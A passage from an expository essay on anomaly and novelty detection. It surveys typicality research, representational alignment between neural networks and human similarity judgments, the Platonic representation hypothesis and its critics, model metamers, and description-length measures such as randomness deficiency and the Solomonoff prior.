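| All odd numbers | 50 | 1/950 | 140 | 1/5.9 |
| All odd primes | 24 | 1/51 | 87 | 1.1 |
| Odd, 3 to 19 | 9 | 1 | 90 | 1 |
| Prime, 3 to 19 | 7 | 2.7 | 70 | 2.7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 26 | 40 | 26 |

With the new weights, "all odd primes" ranks above "odd from 3 to 19", even though the primes rule has more members. A learner might then accept 97 more readily than 9. Changing the weights can reverse which of two rules is smaller if they only overlap, as many pairs do, but not if one contains the other.

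The size principle may not apply to the guessing game. If the person asking the questions chose 3, 5, 13 and 19, the numbers weren't draws from the concept, and every rule that fits predicts the answers equally well. The factor of 950 then becomes 1, and only the priors distinguish the rules. The principle is better suited to a system that learns from good burritos if cooks picked them at random from those they normally serve. If they picked the prettiest ones, or one of each flavour, the formula again uses the wrong distribution.

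### Typicality, similarity and membership

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) showed in *What some concepts might not be* that an atypical case can be a definite member of its category, whereas the view under discussion treats it as a doubtful one. They collected typicality ratings for categories with exact definitions and found the same kind of gradation as for fruit or furniture. People rated 3 a better odd number than 447, though they knew that a number is either odd or not. Ratings can also reflect stereotypes, since people in the same study judged a mother to be a better example of a female than a comedienne. A system that excluded atypical members would therefore misclassify some odd numbers and treat comediennes unfairly.

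A typical case may also be far from the average. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou showed in 1985 that for categories based on a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet, typicality depends on how close an item comes to an ideal. The ideal diet food has no calories, so the most typical examples lie at the low end of the calorie scale, where a density detector might flag them as unusual. A system that maximized typicality would then move toward an extreme, which a conservative concept should prevent. Rein, Goldwater and Markman studied such categories in *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?* and found that people generalized more confidently from average members than from ideal ones, even when they considered the ideal ones more typical.

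People can also judge an object more similar to one category but more likely to belong to another. In 1989 the psychologist Lance Rips asked people about a round object about three inches in diameter, between the sizes of a US quarter and a pizza. Most people considered it more similar to the quarter but more likely to be a pizza, because coins have a fixed size and pizzas don't. A simple calculation matches both judgments. A quarter is just under an inch wide, so the object is about two inches from a quarter and nine inches from a 12-inch pizza. But if pizzas have a standard deviation of three inches and quarters one of a hundredth of an inch, the object is three standard deviations from the average pizza and about 200 from the average quarter. Anyone building a detector has to decide which judgment it should follow.

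People's similarity judgments still depend on which respects they compare, and Medin, Goldstone and Gentner showed in 1993 that the act of comparing can itself determine those respects. People described one ambiguous drawing as having three prongs when they compared it with a three-pronged figure, and four when they compared it with a four-pronged one. People also compare relations between parts. Gentner notes that they typically find AA more similar to BB than to AC, although AA and BB share no letters. A detector that compared the letters one by one would give the opposite answer. These results partly answer Goodman, because people often settle on a respect without anyone naming it. But they also mean that a rating collected in one comparison may not carry over to another.

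### Whether typical means safe

Typicality measures how well a case represents its category, so typical members of a dangerous category are likely to be dangerous. Among Rosch and Mervis's 20 weapons, the most typical were gun, knife, sword and bomb, and the least typical were words, foot and screwdriver. A system that learned "weapon" from people and avoided atypical cases would make guns. Taylor and colleagues' example of making a screwdriver works better because an ordinary screwdriver is fairly harmless.

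Even in a harmless category, typicality protects only against differences that people notice. A burrito containing botulinum toxin may look and taste like any other, so raters could give it the highest typicality rating. They might give a low rating to a burrito wrapped in lettuce, though it could be the safest choice for someone who can't eat wheat.

One could instead ask people to rate how good an example each burrito is of "food that is safe to eat". This makes safety part of the category, but the category is then one of Barsalou's goal-based categories, whose best examples may be extreme. A system that aimed for the highest ratings might produce a sterile, overcooked burrito that nobody would want to eat.

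## The view that learned features can stand in for human similarity

Human ratings are expensive, and people can't rate everything a machine might make. A neural network turns each image or word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so any two can be compared by measuring how close their embeddings are. Some researchers therefore hope to use a network's learned features in place of human similarity judgments, perhaps after adjusting the features with some human ratings. This depends on representational alignment, the degree to which two systems, here a network and a person, agree on which things are similar.

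### Measuring agreement

In one common test, people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. The other two count as the most similar pair. For a network, researchers compute the similarity of each pair of embeddings, and the picture outside the most similar pair is the network's odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triples for which the network's odd one out matches the person's, and guessing gives 33.3%. The main dataset, THINGS, has 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about photographs of 1,854 objects. People often disagree about these triples, so the highest accuracy that can be expected of a model is about 66.7%.

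Researchers also ask people to rate the similarity of pairs, or to arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones are close together. Either method gives a matrix with one similarity for each pair of objects. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the rank correlation between the entries of the human matrix and the network's matrix.

These measures average over many pairs or triples, so one strange object has little effect on them. Suppose there are ten burritos and ten soups, and one of the burritos is mouldy. A network puts dishes of the same kind at a distance of 1 and dishes of different kinds at a distance of 10. A person agrees, except that the mouldy burrito is 10 away from everything. The two sets of distances match for 181 of the 190 pairs and have a correlation of 0.91. But a nearest-neighbour detector trained on the nine good burritos gives the mouldy one a score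 of 10 if it uses the person's distances. If it uses the network's, the score is 1, the same as for a fresh burrito. With 50 burritos and 50 soups, and still only one mouldy burrito, the correlation rises to 0.98, but the detector's scores stay the same.

Each of *n* objects appears in 2/*n* of the pairs and 3/*n* of the triples. For the 1,854 objects in THINGS, 3/*n* is 0.16%. A network could get every triple containing a particular object wrong and lose at most 0.16 percentage points of accuracy on randomly drawn triples.

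### Fitting networks to human choices

Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce features that capture human similarity judgments. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that larger networks trained on ImageNet classified images more accurately but didn't consistently match those judgments better. A linear transformation of the features, learned from people's odd-one-out choices, improved the match substantially.

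Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, tested whether such an adjustment also helps with anomaly detection. They replaced each embedding *x* with *Wx* + *b* and computed the similarities *S* from the new embeddings. They modelled the probability that people see *a* and *b* as the closest pair among *i*, *j* and *k* as

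$$p(\{a,b\}) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

The "naive" version fits *W* and *b* to maximize the probability of the recorded human choices, with a penalty on large weights. The "gLocal" version also penalizes changing which images are close together. The table shows results for two versions of CLIP, the network that matches images with captions.

| Measure | Original features | Naive | gLocal |
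|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy, first CLIP model | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Images that kept their nearest neighbour | – | 12.2% | 76.3% |
| Average anomaly-detection AUROC, first CLIP model | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| Odd-one-out accuracy, CLIP trained on LAION-2B | 47.5% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| Average anomaly-detection AUROC, CLIP trained on LAION-2B | 94.8% | 93.1% | 96.7% |

The naive and gLocal versions match people's similarity judgments about equally well, but they have very different neighbours and perform differently at anomaly detection. For the second model, the naive version detected anomalies less well than the original features did. The THINGS triples consist of random objects, so people's answers mostly reflect broad categories such as animals or food. These answers contain little information about which two dogs are most alike, so the naive version can distort such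 details.

The gLocal version helped most when the normal test images showed new subtypes of the normal category. On one such test, the first CLIP model's AUROC rose from 73.7% to 87.1%. Networks trained only on ImageNet didn't benefit, possibly because their features lack the concepts that people use. Fitting the adjustment to deliberately wrong odd-one-out answers left performance unchanged or made it much worse, which suggests that the human judgments caused the improvement. However, the anomalies in these benchmarks come from other labelled categories, so scores depend more on how well the features capture human categories than on how sensitive they are to a rare fault.

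Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, scaled up the approach in work that *Nature* published in 2025. Their method, AligNet, has three steps:

1. Fit a "teacher" network to the THINGS choices. This raised its odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%, or from about a third to 85% of the way between chance and the ceiling.
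2. Use the teacher to judge ten million triples of ImageNet photographs.
3. Fine-tune other networks to reproduce the teacher's answers, including how certain it is of each one.

The researchers then collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people at three levels of detail. The ranges below cover different networks.

| Type of triple | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Agreement among people |
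|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three images from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two images from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A network can score higher than the agreement among people because the test compares it with the majority's choice, and individuals often differ from the majority. Fine-tuning improved the broad categories most. For example, one network placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds before fine-tuning, and near other animals afterwards.

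Fine-tuning also raised accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons where networks saw only one example of each category. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These results support using human similarity to make networks more robust. But agreement within a category remained below the human level, and many anomalies belong to the same category as normal items, as a damaged screw does. Muttenthaler and colleagues also caution that human judgments can be flawed and may vary between individuals and cultures.

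### Shared dimensions, categories and typicality

A network and a person can make the same choice for different reasons, which an accuracy score doesn't show. Asked for the odd one out among a banana, a lemon and a dog, both may pick the dog, the person because it isn't a fruit and the network because it isn't yellow. With a banana, a plum and a yellow toy car, the person would then pick the car and the network would pick the plum. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) addresses this by extracting the main dimensions behind people's odd-one-out choices and behind a network's choices on 24,102 images. Visual properties dominated the network's dimensions much more than the human ones.

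*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared embeddings from more than 40 language models with human ratings from classic experiments, including Rosch's, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. The study excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. The researchers grouped the items by their embeddings and compared the groups with the human categories. At each model's best layer, agreement averaged about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating some models a hundred times its size.

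Typicality was a much harder test. If a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, the embedding of "robin" should be closer to that of "bird". The rank correlation between this closeness and human ratings was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most text-generating models. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.15 means the model and people put a random pair of items in the same order about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The layers that best separated the categories were also worse at typicality than the input layer.

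These results count against a detector that measures distance to a category name. Language models may still contain information about typicality that the distances between embeddings don't capture, since a model might rank robins and penguins correctly if prompted.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Optimists expect the choice of features to matter less as networks improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If the hypothesis is correct, similarity measured with learned features would increasingly reflect the world instead of a designer's choices.

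Their main measure is the overlap between nearest neighbours. If *N<sub>k</sub><sup>A</sup>(i)* is the set of the *k* objects closest to object *i* in network *A*, the score for networks *A* and *B* is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were more similar to one another. A second comparison, between language models and vision models, used Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the images a vision model represented as similar.

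Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealized world of discrete events that cameras and words record without losing information. Some networks learn to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity such a network gives to *a* and *b* equals, up to a constant,

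$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where *P(a,b)* is the probability that they occur close together. If plates and forks each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, they co-occur 50 times as often as they would by chance. This ratio is the same for pictures of plates and forks as for the words, so vision and language networks would learn the same similarities.

This is an attractive answer to the problem of coordinates, because the ratio stays the same under any reversible re-description. But someone still has to decide how close in time counts as "together". The ratio is also hard to estimate for rare things, and a network trained without any examples of mould on a burrito has no data on what else occurs with it.

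Huh and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A caption doesn't contain everything in a picture, so real observations differ from those assumed in the proof. Systems built for one narrow task may not converge, and researchers' preference for human-like systems may explain some of the convergence. The overlap between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong or weak alignment.

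### Tests of convergence

Some of the reported convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that embeddings with more dimensions can look more similar by chance. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, which raises the score of the best-matching pair. To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that the captions no longer matched the images, reran the whole analysis each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced.

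One global measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the pairwise similarities at once. The correction lowered its correlation with language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

Neighbour overlap may also be a coarse measure of similarity. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the original test looked for ten neighbours among only 1,024 images, so two networks could agree because nothing closer was available. With 15 million candidates, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For instance, a vision model might find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car.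 The overlap between two vision models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Newer language models were also less aligned than the original trend predicted from their scores on reasoning tests.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that at least part of this drop is an effect of scale, because ten neighbours among millions are a much smaller neighbourhood than ten among a thousand. It also argues that the question of global convergence remains open, since the corrected CKA trend keeps its direction under the original study's preprocessing. The point about scale is fair, and overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow with the collection. But a detector often has to make fine distinctions, and vision and language models agree poorly on those.

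*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) examined separately whether models agree on which objects are neighbours and on how far apart they are. It compared 204 pairs of vision and language models, giving each shared neighbour less weight the more its distance differed between the two models. The overlap score fell to 39% of its original value when a 10% difference in distance cut the weight to about 0.39, and to 6% when a 1% difference cut the weight by nearly as much. More capable models tended to agree more, but this tendency weakened as the test became stricter. However, agreement on which objects are linked extended beyond local neighbourhoods to the shortest network of links joining all the objects.

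Distances matter for novelty detection because even a very strange case has a nearest neighbour. In two networks, the closest normal example to a mouldy burrito can be a fresh burrito, but at a distance of 1 in one network and 10 in the other. Convergence on nearest neighbours, the best-supported form of convergence, therefore doesn't ensure that the networks' novelty scores match.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that there is no consensus on what the networks are supposed to be converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings of different kinds of data share structure, but argues that representations can't converge on a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution isn't a representation.

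*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose horses activate a feature, and so do cows on dark nights. The feature could stand for "horse", with occasional mistakes, or for "horse or cow on a dark night". The paper argues that the correlations used to support the Platonic hypothesis can't settle such questions. This matters for a novelty detector because the two readings differ only on the unusual case, the cow on a dark night.

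### Inputs that look the same to a network

A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activity as a natural input in a chosen layer of a network. Researchers make one by adjusting an image or sound until its activity in that layer matches the natural input's. If the match is exact, any novelty score calculated only from that layer must be the same for both inputs.

As *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) recounts, Jenelle Feather and colleagues asked people in 2023 to sort metamers from more than a dozen vision networks into 16 categories. People could recognize some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and accuracy fell almost to chance. The same happened with spoken words and two hearing models. Training the networks to resist adversarial examples helped most, but didn't make the metamers fully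 recognizable.

Later work qualifies this result. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognizable, but finds that metamers made to match several networks at once can look natural. Much of the mismatch may be specific to individual networks, which is a reason to combine them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses another method to find images that a network's late layers represent similarly. Other networks recognized these images far more often than they recognized late-layer metamers, even though the images differed more from the original photographs, so some of the variation that a network is insensitive to is harmless.

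A camera is unlikely to produce a metamer by accident. The risk is greater for a conservative concept, because an optimizer searching for inputs that fit a network's representation of a burrito could find one that no person would recognize as a burrito.

Conversely, the predictive but unrecognizable features that Buckner discussed can lead a network to separate cases that look identical to people. This may be an error, but it may also be an advantage, since a hidden fault might show up only in such features. In that case, forcing the network to match human similarity could remove the evidence a detector needs to find the fault.

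### Average agreement and unusual inputs

A simple bound shows how much an average guarantees. Let *e(x)* be 1 if a network and a person disagree about case *x* and 0 if they agree. Suppose researchers measure agreement on cases with density *p*, but the detector later meets cases with density *r*. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_r[e] = \int e(x)\,\frac{r(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx \;\le\; \left(\max_x \frac{r(x)}{p(x)}\right)\mathbb{E}_p[e]$$

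If learned features and human judgments of similarity disagree on 0.1% of test cases, and no kind of case is more than 100 times as common later as it was in the test, they will disagree on at most 10% of later cases. If some kinds become 1,000 times as common, the bound rises to 100% and is uninformative. The bound also does not apply to cases that the test could never have included.

The "bits of unnaturalness" in the forum proposal about burritos are the base-2 logarithm of the largest value of *r/p*, so ten bits correspond to a factor of 1,024. With 99.9% agreement on natural burritos, there could therefore still be total disagreement about the designs of a machine with ten bits of unnaturalness.

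This is a worst case, and the gains on ImageNet-A suggest that fitting ordinary human judgments often helps with harder images too. But an optimizer that searches for high scores tends to select the cases where the score is wrong. Researchers can tighten the bound by also collecting human judgments about unusual cases, though they then have to decide which kinds to include.

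## The view that description length gives one universal measure

Detectors built on features, backgrounds or human ratings find only the kinds of anomaly that someone anticipated. Algorithmic information theory, which studies how short a description of an object can be, offers the strongest hope of avoiding this limitation. On this view, a case is anomalous if a computer program can describe it in fewer bits than expected from its probability, whatever pattern the program uses.

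### Kolmogorov complexity and invariance

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer *U* print *x*:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

A computer is universal if it can imitate every other computer. The conditional complexity *K(x|y)* is the length of the shortest program on such a computer that prints *x* when given *y* as input. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A short loop can print the 9s, but a program for the random digits generally has to contain them all.

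Programs have different lengths in different languages, so *K* seems to depend on the choice of language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. Chater and Vitányi outline the proof with the languages C++ and Java. Let *c*<sub>1</sub> be the length of a C++ program that translates Java into C++. Putting this translator in front of the shortest Java program for *x* gives a C++ program for *x*, so the C++ complexity is at most the Java complexity plus *c*<sub>1</sub>. The same argument works in the other direction with a translator of length *c*<sub>2</sub>. If *c* is the larger of the two lengths, then for every *x*

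$$|K_{\text{C++}}(x) - K_{\text{Java}}(x)| \le c$$

The constant doesn't depend on *x*. If the translators take 10,000 bits, the complexity of a billion-bit file can differ between the two languages by at most 10,000 bits, which hardly matters.

### Randomness deficiency

The best code for samples from a distribution *P* uses about −log *P(x)* bits for the case *x*, with logarithms to base 2. Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, score a case by how far the shortest program beats this code:

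$$\delta(x) = -\log P(x) - K(x \mid P^*)$$

Here *P*\* is the shortest program that computes *P*, and the program for *x* may use it without counting its length. The score, called the randomness deficiency of *x*, is an ideal version of the earlier compressor-based score, with the best possible compressor in place of a real one.

A large deficiency is rare among cases that really come from *P*. The average of 2<sup>δ</sup> under *P* is

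$$\sum_x P(x)\,2^{\delta(x)} = \sum_x 2^{-K(x \mid P^*)} \le 1$$

The inequality holds because, in this version of the theory, no valid program is the beginning of another. A non-negative score whose average under *P* is at most 1 is called an expectation-bounded test, or e-test. The probability that such a score exceeds a million is at most one in a million, so a deficiency of 20 bits or more occurs at most about once in a million draws.

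Ebtekar and colleagues also explain why no other test of this kind can do much better. Multiplying an e-test by *P(x)* gives a function *Q(x)* whose sum is at most 1, so every e-test is a ratio *Q(x)/P(x)* of some background to the data's distribution. This is the earlier density ratio turned upside down. Now take every *Q* that is semicomputable, meaning that a computer can approach its values from below, and mix them all with weights *w<sub>i</sub>* = 2<sup>−*K*(*i*|*P*\*)</sup>. Every term is non-negative, so for each background *Q<sub>i</sub>*

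$$\log \frac{\sum_j w_j Q_j(x)}{P(x)} \;\ge\; \log\frac{Q_i(x)}{P(x)} - K(i \mid P^*)$$

The mixture equals 2<sup>−*K*(*x*|*P*\*)</sup> up to a constant factor, so the left side is the randomness deficiency up to a constant. The deficiency therefore dominates every semicomputable e-test, meaning that it falls below the test's logarithm by at most a constant, which grows with the length of the test's description. The user doesn't have to pick a feature or a background in advance, because the mixture contains every one that a program can describe.

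The constant also limits what the theorem guarantees. Someone could design a test that flags one particular random-looking sequence of a thousand bits, but describing that test takes about a thousand bits. This cancels the test's advantage, so the universal test doesn't flag the sequence.

### A thousand zeros and an exact zero

Suppose a fair coin, with heads recorded as 1 and tails as 0, gives a thousand zeros in a row. Every sequence of a thousand tosses has the same probability, so a score based on probability alone can't distinguish this one from the others. The typical-set test described earlier can't either, because the sequence's log-probability is exactly average. But −log *P(x)* is 1,000 bits, and a program that prints the zeros might take only 50 bits, so the deficiency is the difference, 950 bits. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 also has a deficiency close to 1,000,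 as do the first thousand binary digits of π, though a test that counted zeros would miss both. For nearly all sequences, the shortest program is about as long as the sequence, so the deficiency is close to zero.

Some practical detectors do the reverse and flag cases that compress unusually badly. Ebtekar and colleagues show that randomness deficiency catches many of these cases too. Suppose each of a thousand bits should be a 1 with probability 10%. A typical sequence has about 100 ones and needs about 469 bits, which matches its −log *P(x)*. A random-looking sequence with 500 ones needs about 1,000 bits, but its −log *P(x)* is 1,737. Its deficiency is therefore about 737 bits, even though its program is longer than the typical sequence's.

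The other case is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, recorded to six decimal places. The most probable reading is 0, so it is the most normal value by every score based on density or distance from the mean. Its −log *P(x)* is 21.3 bits, compared with 21.4 bits for an ordinary reading such as 0.483917. But the ordinary reading takes about 21 bits to write out, and 0 takes almost none. The deficiency of 0 is therefore about 21 bits higher than that of an ordinary reading.

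This verdict makes sense if the readings come from a sensor, since an exact zero may mean that the sensor has been unplugged. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of several sensors that all report the same idle value. Extreme values still score high. A reading near 10 with six arbitrary decimals has a −log *P(x)* of about 93 bits and takes about 30 bits to write out. For bell curves in general, the leading term of the deficiency is proportional to the squared Mahalanobis distance.

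### Re-descriptions and distances

Randomness deficiency also comes close to satisfying Le Lan and Dinh's invariance principle. Suppose one program converts each recorded case to a new description and another converts it back. Each case keeps its probability, and a program that produces the old description can produce the new one if the conversion program is added to it. The deficiency therefore changes by at most about the length of the conversion programs. Replacing each recorded tube radius with its fourth power takes very little code, so it can change the scores only slightly.

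Le Lan and Dinh's proof that a re-description can swap an outlier and an inlier doesn't rule out a universal measure. The program for a map that swaps the thousand zeros with one particular random sequence has to contain that sequence, so it is about a thousand bits long and can change the deficiency by about that much. A re-description can change the universal score by a large amount only if it is contrived enough to need a long program.

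Chater and Vitányi use program length to measure psychological similarity. Their information distance between *x* and *y* is roughly the length of the shortest program that turns each into the other:

$$D(x,y) = \max\{K(x \mid y),\, K(y \mid x)\}$$

A black-and-white photograph and its negative differ at every pixel, but the instruction to swap black and white is short, so their information distance is small. Chater and Vitányi consider all distances that a computer can approximate from above and that don't place too many items close together. Up to a constant, information distance is the smallest of these, so if any of them puts two things close together, information distance does too. Goodman complained that any two things are alike in some respect. Information distance allows every computable respect but adds the length of its description to the distance.

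A distance based on description length is small whenever a short instruction turns one object into the other, which is a drawback for detecting danger. If the descriptions are recipes, a poisoned burrito is very close to a safe one, because "add botulinum toxin" is a short instruction.

### What the measure still takes as given

The deficiency depends on *P*, which someone has to choose. A thousand zeros are anomalous for a fair coin, but if *P* assigns a probability of one half to a stuck recorder that prints only zeros, their −log *P(x)* is 1 bit and they are no longer anomalous. Making *P* universal as well doesn't help, because if *P(x)* were 2<sup>−*K(x)*</sup>, the two terms of the deficiency would nearly cancel and nothing would stand out.

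The theorem also assumes a canonical way of writing cases as strings, but Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that there are many ways to encode something like the state of the stock market. If values are recorded to one decimal place instead of six, the exact zero has a −log *P(x)* of only 4.6 bits, so rounding nearly removes the anomaly. An encoding can also omit relevant information, as when the string is a photograph of a burrito and no program can recover a toxin that the camera didn't record.

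The constant in the invariance theorem is negligible for long strings but not for short ones. Twenty zeros in a row from a fair coin have a probability of about one in a million, so their −log *P(x)* is 20 bits. On a computer where a loop takes 50 bits, the shortest program for these zeros lists them, as it would for any other twenty tosses, so they don't stand out. They do stand out on a computer with a five-bit command for repetition, because a program using that command is shorter than one that lists them.

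Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, note that a change of computer can reverse which of two strings is simpler. A designer can "bury" a long random string inside the machine, so that a very short program prints it, or build a universal machine on which strings of zeros are complex because it rarely prints them. Randomness tests can vary too. Hölzl and Shafer (2014), in *Universality, Optimality, and Randomness Deficiency*, study tests on infinite sequences that catch every non-random sequence but don't dominate all other tests, which makes them universal only in a weaker sense. Such tests can distort randomness deficiencies chaotically, so agreement up to a constant requires tests that dominate all others.

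Finally, no program can compute *K* for every string. A computer can run more and more programs and keep the shortest one that prints *x*, but there is in general no way to determine whether a shorter one exists, so the estimate of *K* may be too high but never too low. For a computable *P*, finding a short program is therefore good evidence of an anomaly, but failing to find one doesn't establish that the case is ordinary. This is a problem for a conservative concept, which requires that assurance.

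Practical versions replace *K* with a real compressor. Ebtekar and colleagues simulated a chain of four quantities, each equal to the previous one plus a random ten-digit number between 0 and 1. In each run they altered one of these random numbers so that all but one of its digits were zero. The Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm identified the altered step in all 100 runs. But the anomaly consisted of repeated digits, and this algorithm works by exploiting repetition. It would not flag the digits of π as anomalous.

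### Computers that make grue simple

Description length looks like a natural answer to Goodman's riddle, since "always green" seems simpler than a rule that changes at a date. In 1964 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff turned this preference for simplicity into a prior probability, known as the universal or Solomonoff prior. It gives a sequence beginning with *x* the weight

$$\lambda_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

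where the sum leaves out programs that merely extend a shorter one already counted. Each additional bit halves a program's weight. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a way to reconcile Occam's preference for simple explanations with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits.

Some universal computers favour grue-like patterns. Neth contrasts "natural" machines, on which endless zeros are simpler than ten zeros followed by ones, with "gruesome" machines, on which the order is reversed. A natural computer *U* can easily be turned into a gruesome one, *U′*, that runs the same programs but flips every bit of output after the tenth. *U′* is still universal, because it can print any string by running *U*'s program for the string with those bits flipped. If *U* needs 20 bits for endless zeros and 32 bits for ten zeros followed by ones, *U′* needs 32 and 20. If these are the only programs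 that matter, then after ten zeros *U* gives odds of 4,096 to 1 that the next bit is a zero, and *U′* gives the same odds that it is a one.

Rathmanner and Hutter propose to exclude pathological machines by calling a computer natural only if an agreed reference machine can imitate it with a short program. This rules out a machine with a long random string built into it, because the imitating program would have to contain the string. It doesn't rule out *U′*, because the instruction to flip every bit after the tenth is short. They also concede that there is no agreed reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular.

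Delahaye and Zenil instead look for naturalness by experiment. They ran all 4,096 Turing machines (simple idealized computers) with two states and two symbols, and 256 cellular automata, which update a row of cells by a fixed rule. They counted how often each three-bit string appeared in the output. After they grouped strings with their mirror images and complements, the groups had the same order of frequency for both kinds of machine. For the Turing machines, 000 made up 43.6% of the output and 111 made up 43.5%. The agreement is encouraging, but the strings are very short, and every Turing machine started from a tape filled with a single symbol, which favours uniform output.

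### Long data and prior knowledge

Rathmanner and Hutter's main reply is that the choice of computer matters only for short data. For a sequence that follows a computable rule, they give a bound on the predictor's total error, where the error at each step is the probability it gave to the wrong outcomes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \big(1 - \text{probability given to the correct next symbol}\big) \le K \ln 2$$

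Here *K* is the complexity of the whole sequence. If *K* is 20 bits on one computer, the total error is at most about 14. If *K* is 1,000 bits larger on another computer, the bound is about 707. Both bounds are finite, so both predictors eventually become nearly certain of the right answer, but the bound doesn't determine when the errors occur, and they could all come at the start.

It also matters whether the computer is chosen before or after the data are seen. If it is chosen before, enough data will overcome its bias. If it is chosen after, a designer can always find a computer that gives a different prediction for the next bit, for example by placing the flip just after the last recorded bit. Neth grants for the sake of argument that long-run convergence gives the method some objectivity, but finds no reason in this to expect green rather than grue after seeing a finite number of emeralds.

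Their other reply is to put prior knowledge before the data. The machine then predicts what follows *yx* rather than *x*, where *y* could in the extreme case contain all scientific knowledge, so even a short *x* is part of a very long string. This would reveal the problem with *U′* at once, because the flip after the tenth bit would make its predictions wrong throughout *y*. It wouldn't reveal the problem with a machine whose flip comes after everything recorded so far.

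The reply is still good practical advice, since nobody builds programming languages with a hidden change in 2030. But then the reason to trust those languages is that people designed them for ordinary purposes, which is close to Goodman's own appeal to entrenched vocabulary.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that the answers to two standard objections to the Solomonoff prior undermine each other. One objection is that the prior depends on a computer, and defenders reply that all Solomonoff priors converge. The other is that nobody can compute the prior. Defenders reply that people can use computable approximations, but those approximations need not converge.

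The invariance theorem implies that each Solomonoff prior gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other Solomonoff prior gives it. Anything with positive probability under one therefore has positive probability under all of them. A standard theorem then implies that their predictions almost surely converge as the priors are updated on more of the same data.

Computable priors lack this property, as a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows. For any computable prior *p*, we can build a sequence in which the next bit is 1 if *p* gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. A computer can generate this sequence because it can compute *p*. Yet *p* never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. Every computable prior therefore rules out some computable pattern that another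 computable prior may allow.

In one of Neth's examples, a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin toss rules out endless zeros in this sense, while another prior gives them a probability of 1. If the data are all zeros, the first keeps giving the next zero a probability of one half, and the second keeps giving it a probability of 1. Neth also cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart (2018) that if one prior rules out something a second prior allows, the second must give some probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence.

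A defender of this view could accept only approximations that agree about what is impossible. But these would all exclude some computable patterns in advance, which the universal prior was meant to avoid. A defender could also say that an agent holds the true Solomonoff prior and uses approximations only to report it, but Neth doubts that any physical agent can hold a prior it can't compute.

The argument shows only that convergence isn't guaranteed, so useful approximations may still agree most of the time. Two good compressors may well assign similar lengths to ordinary files. But agreement on ordinary files is weaker evidence that they will agree on the unusual cases a novelty detector has to judge.

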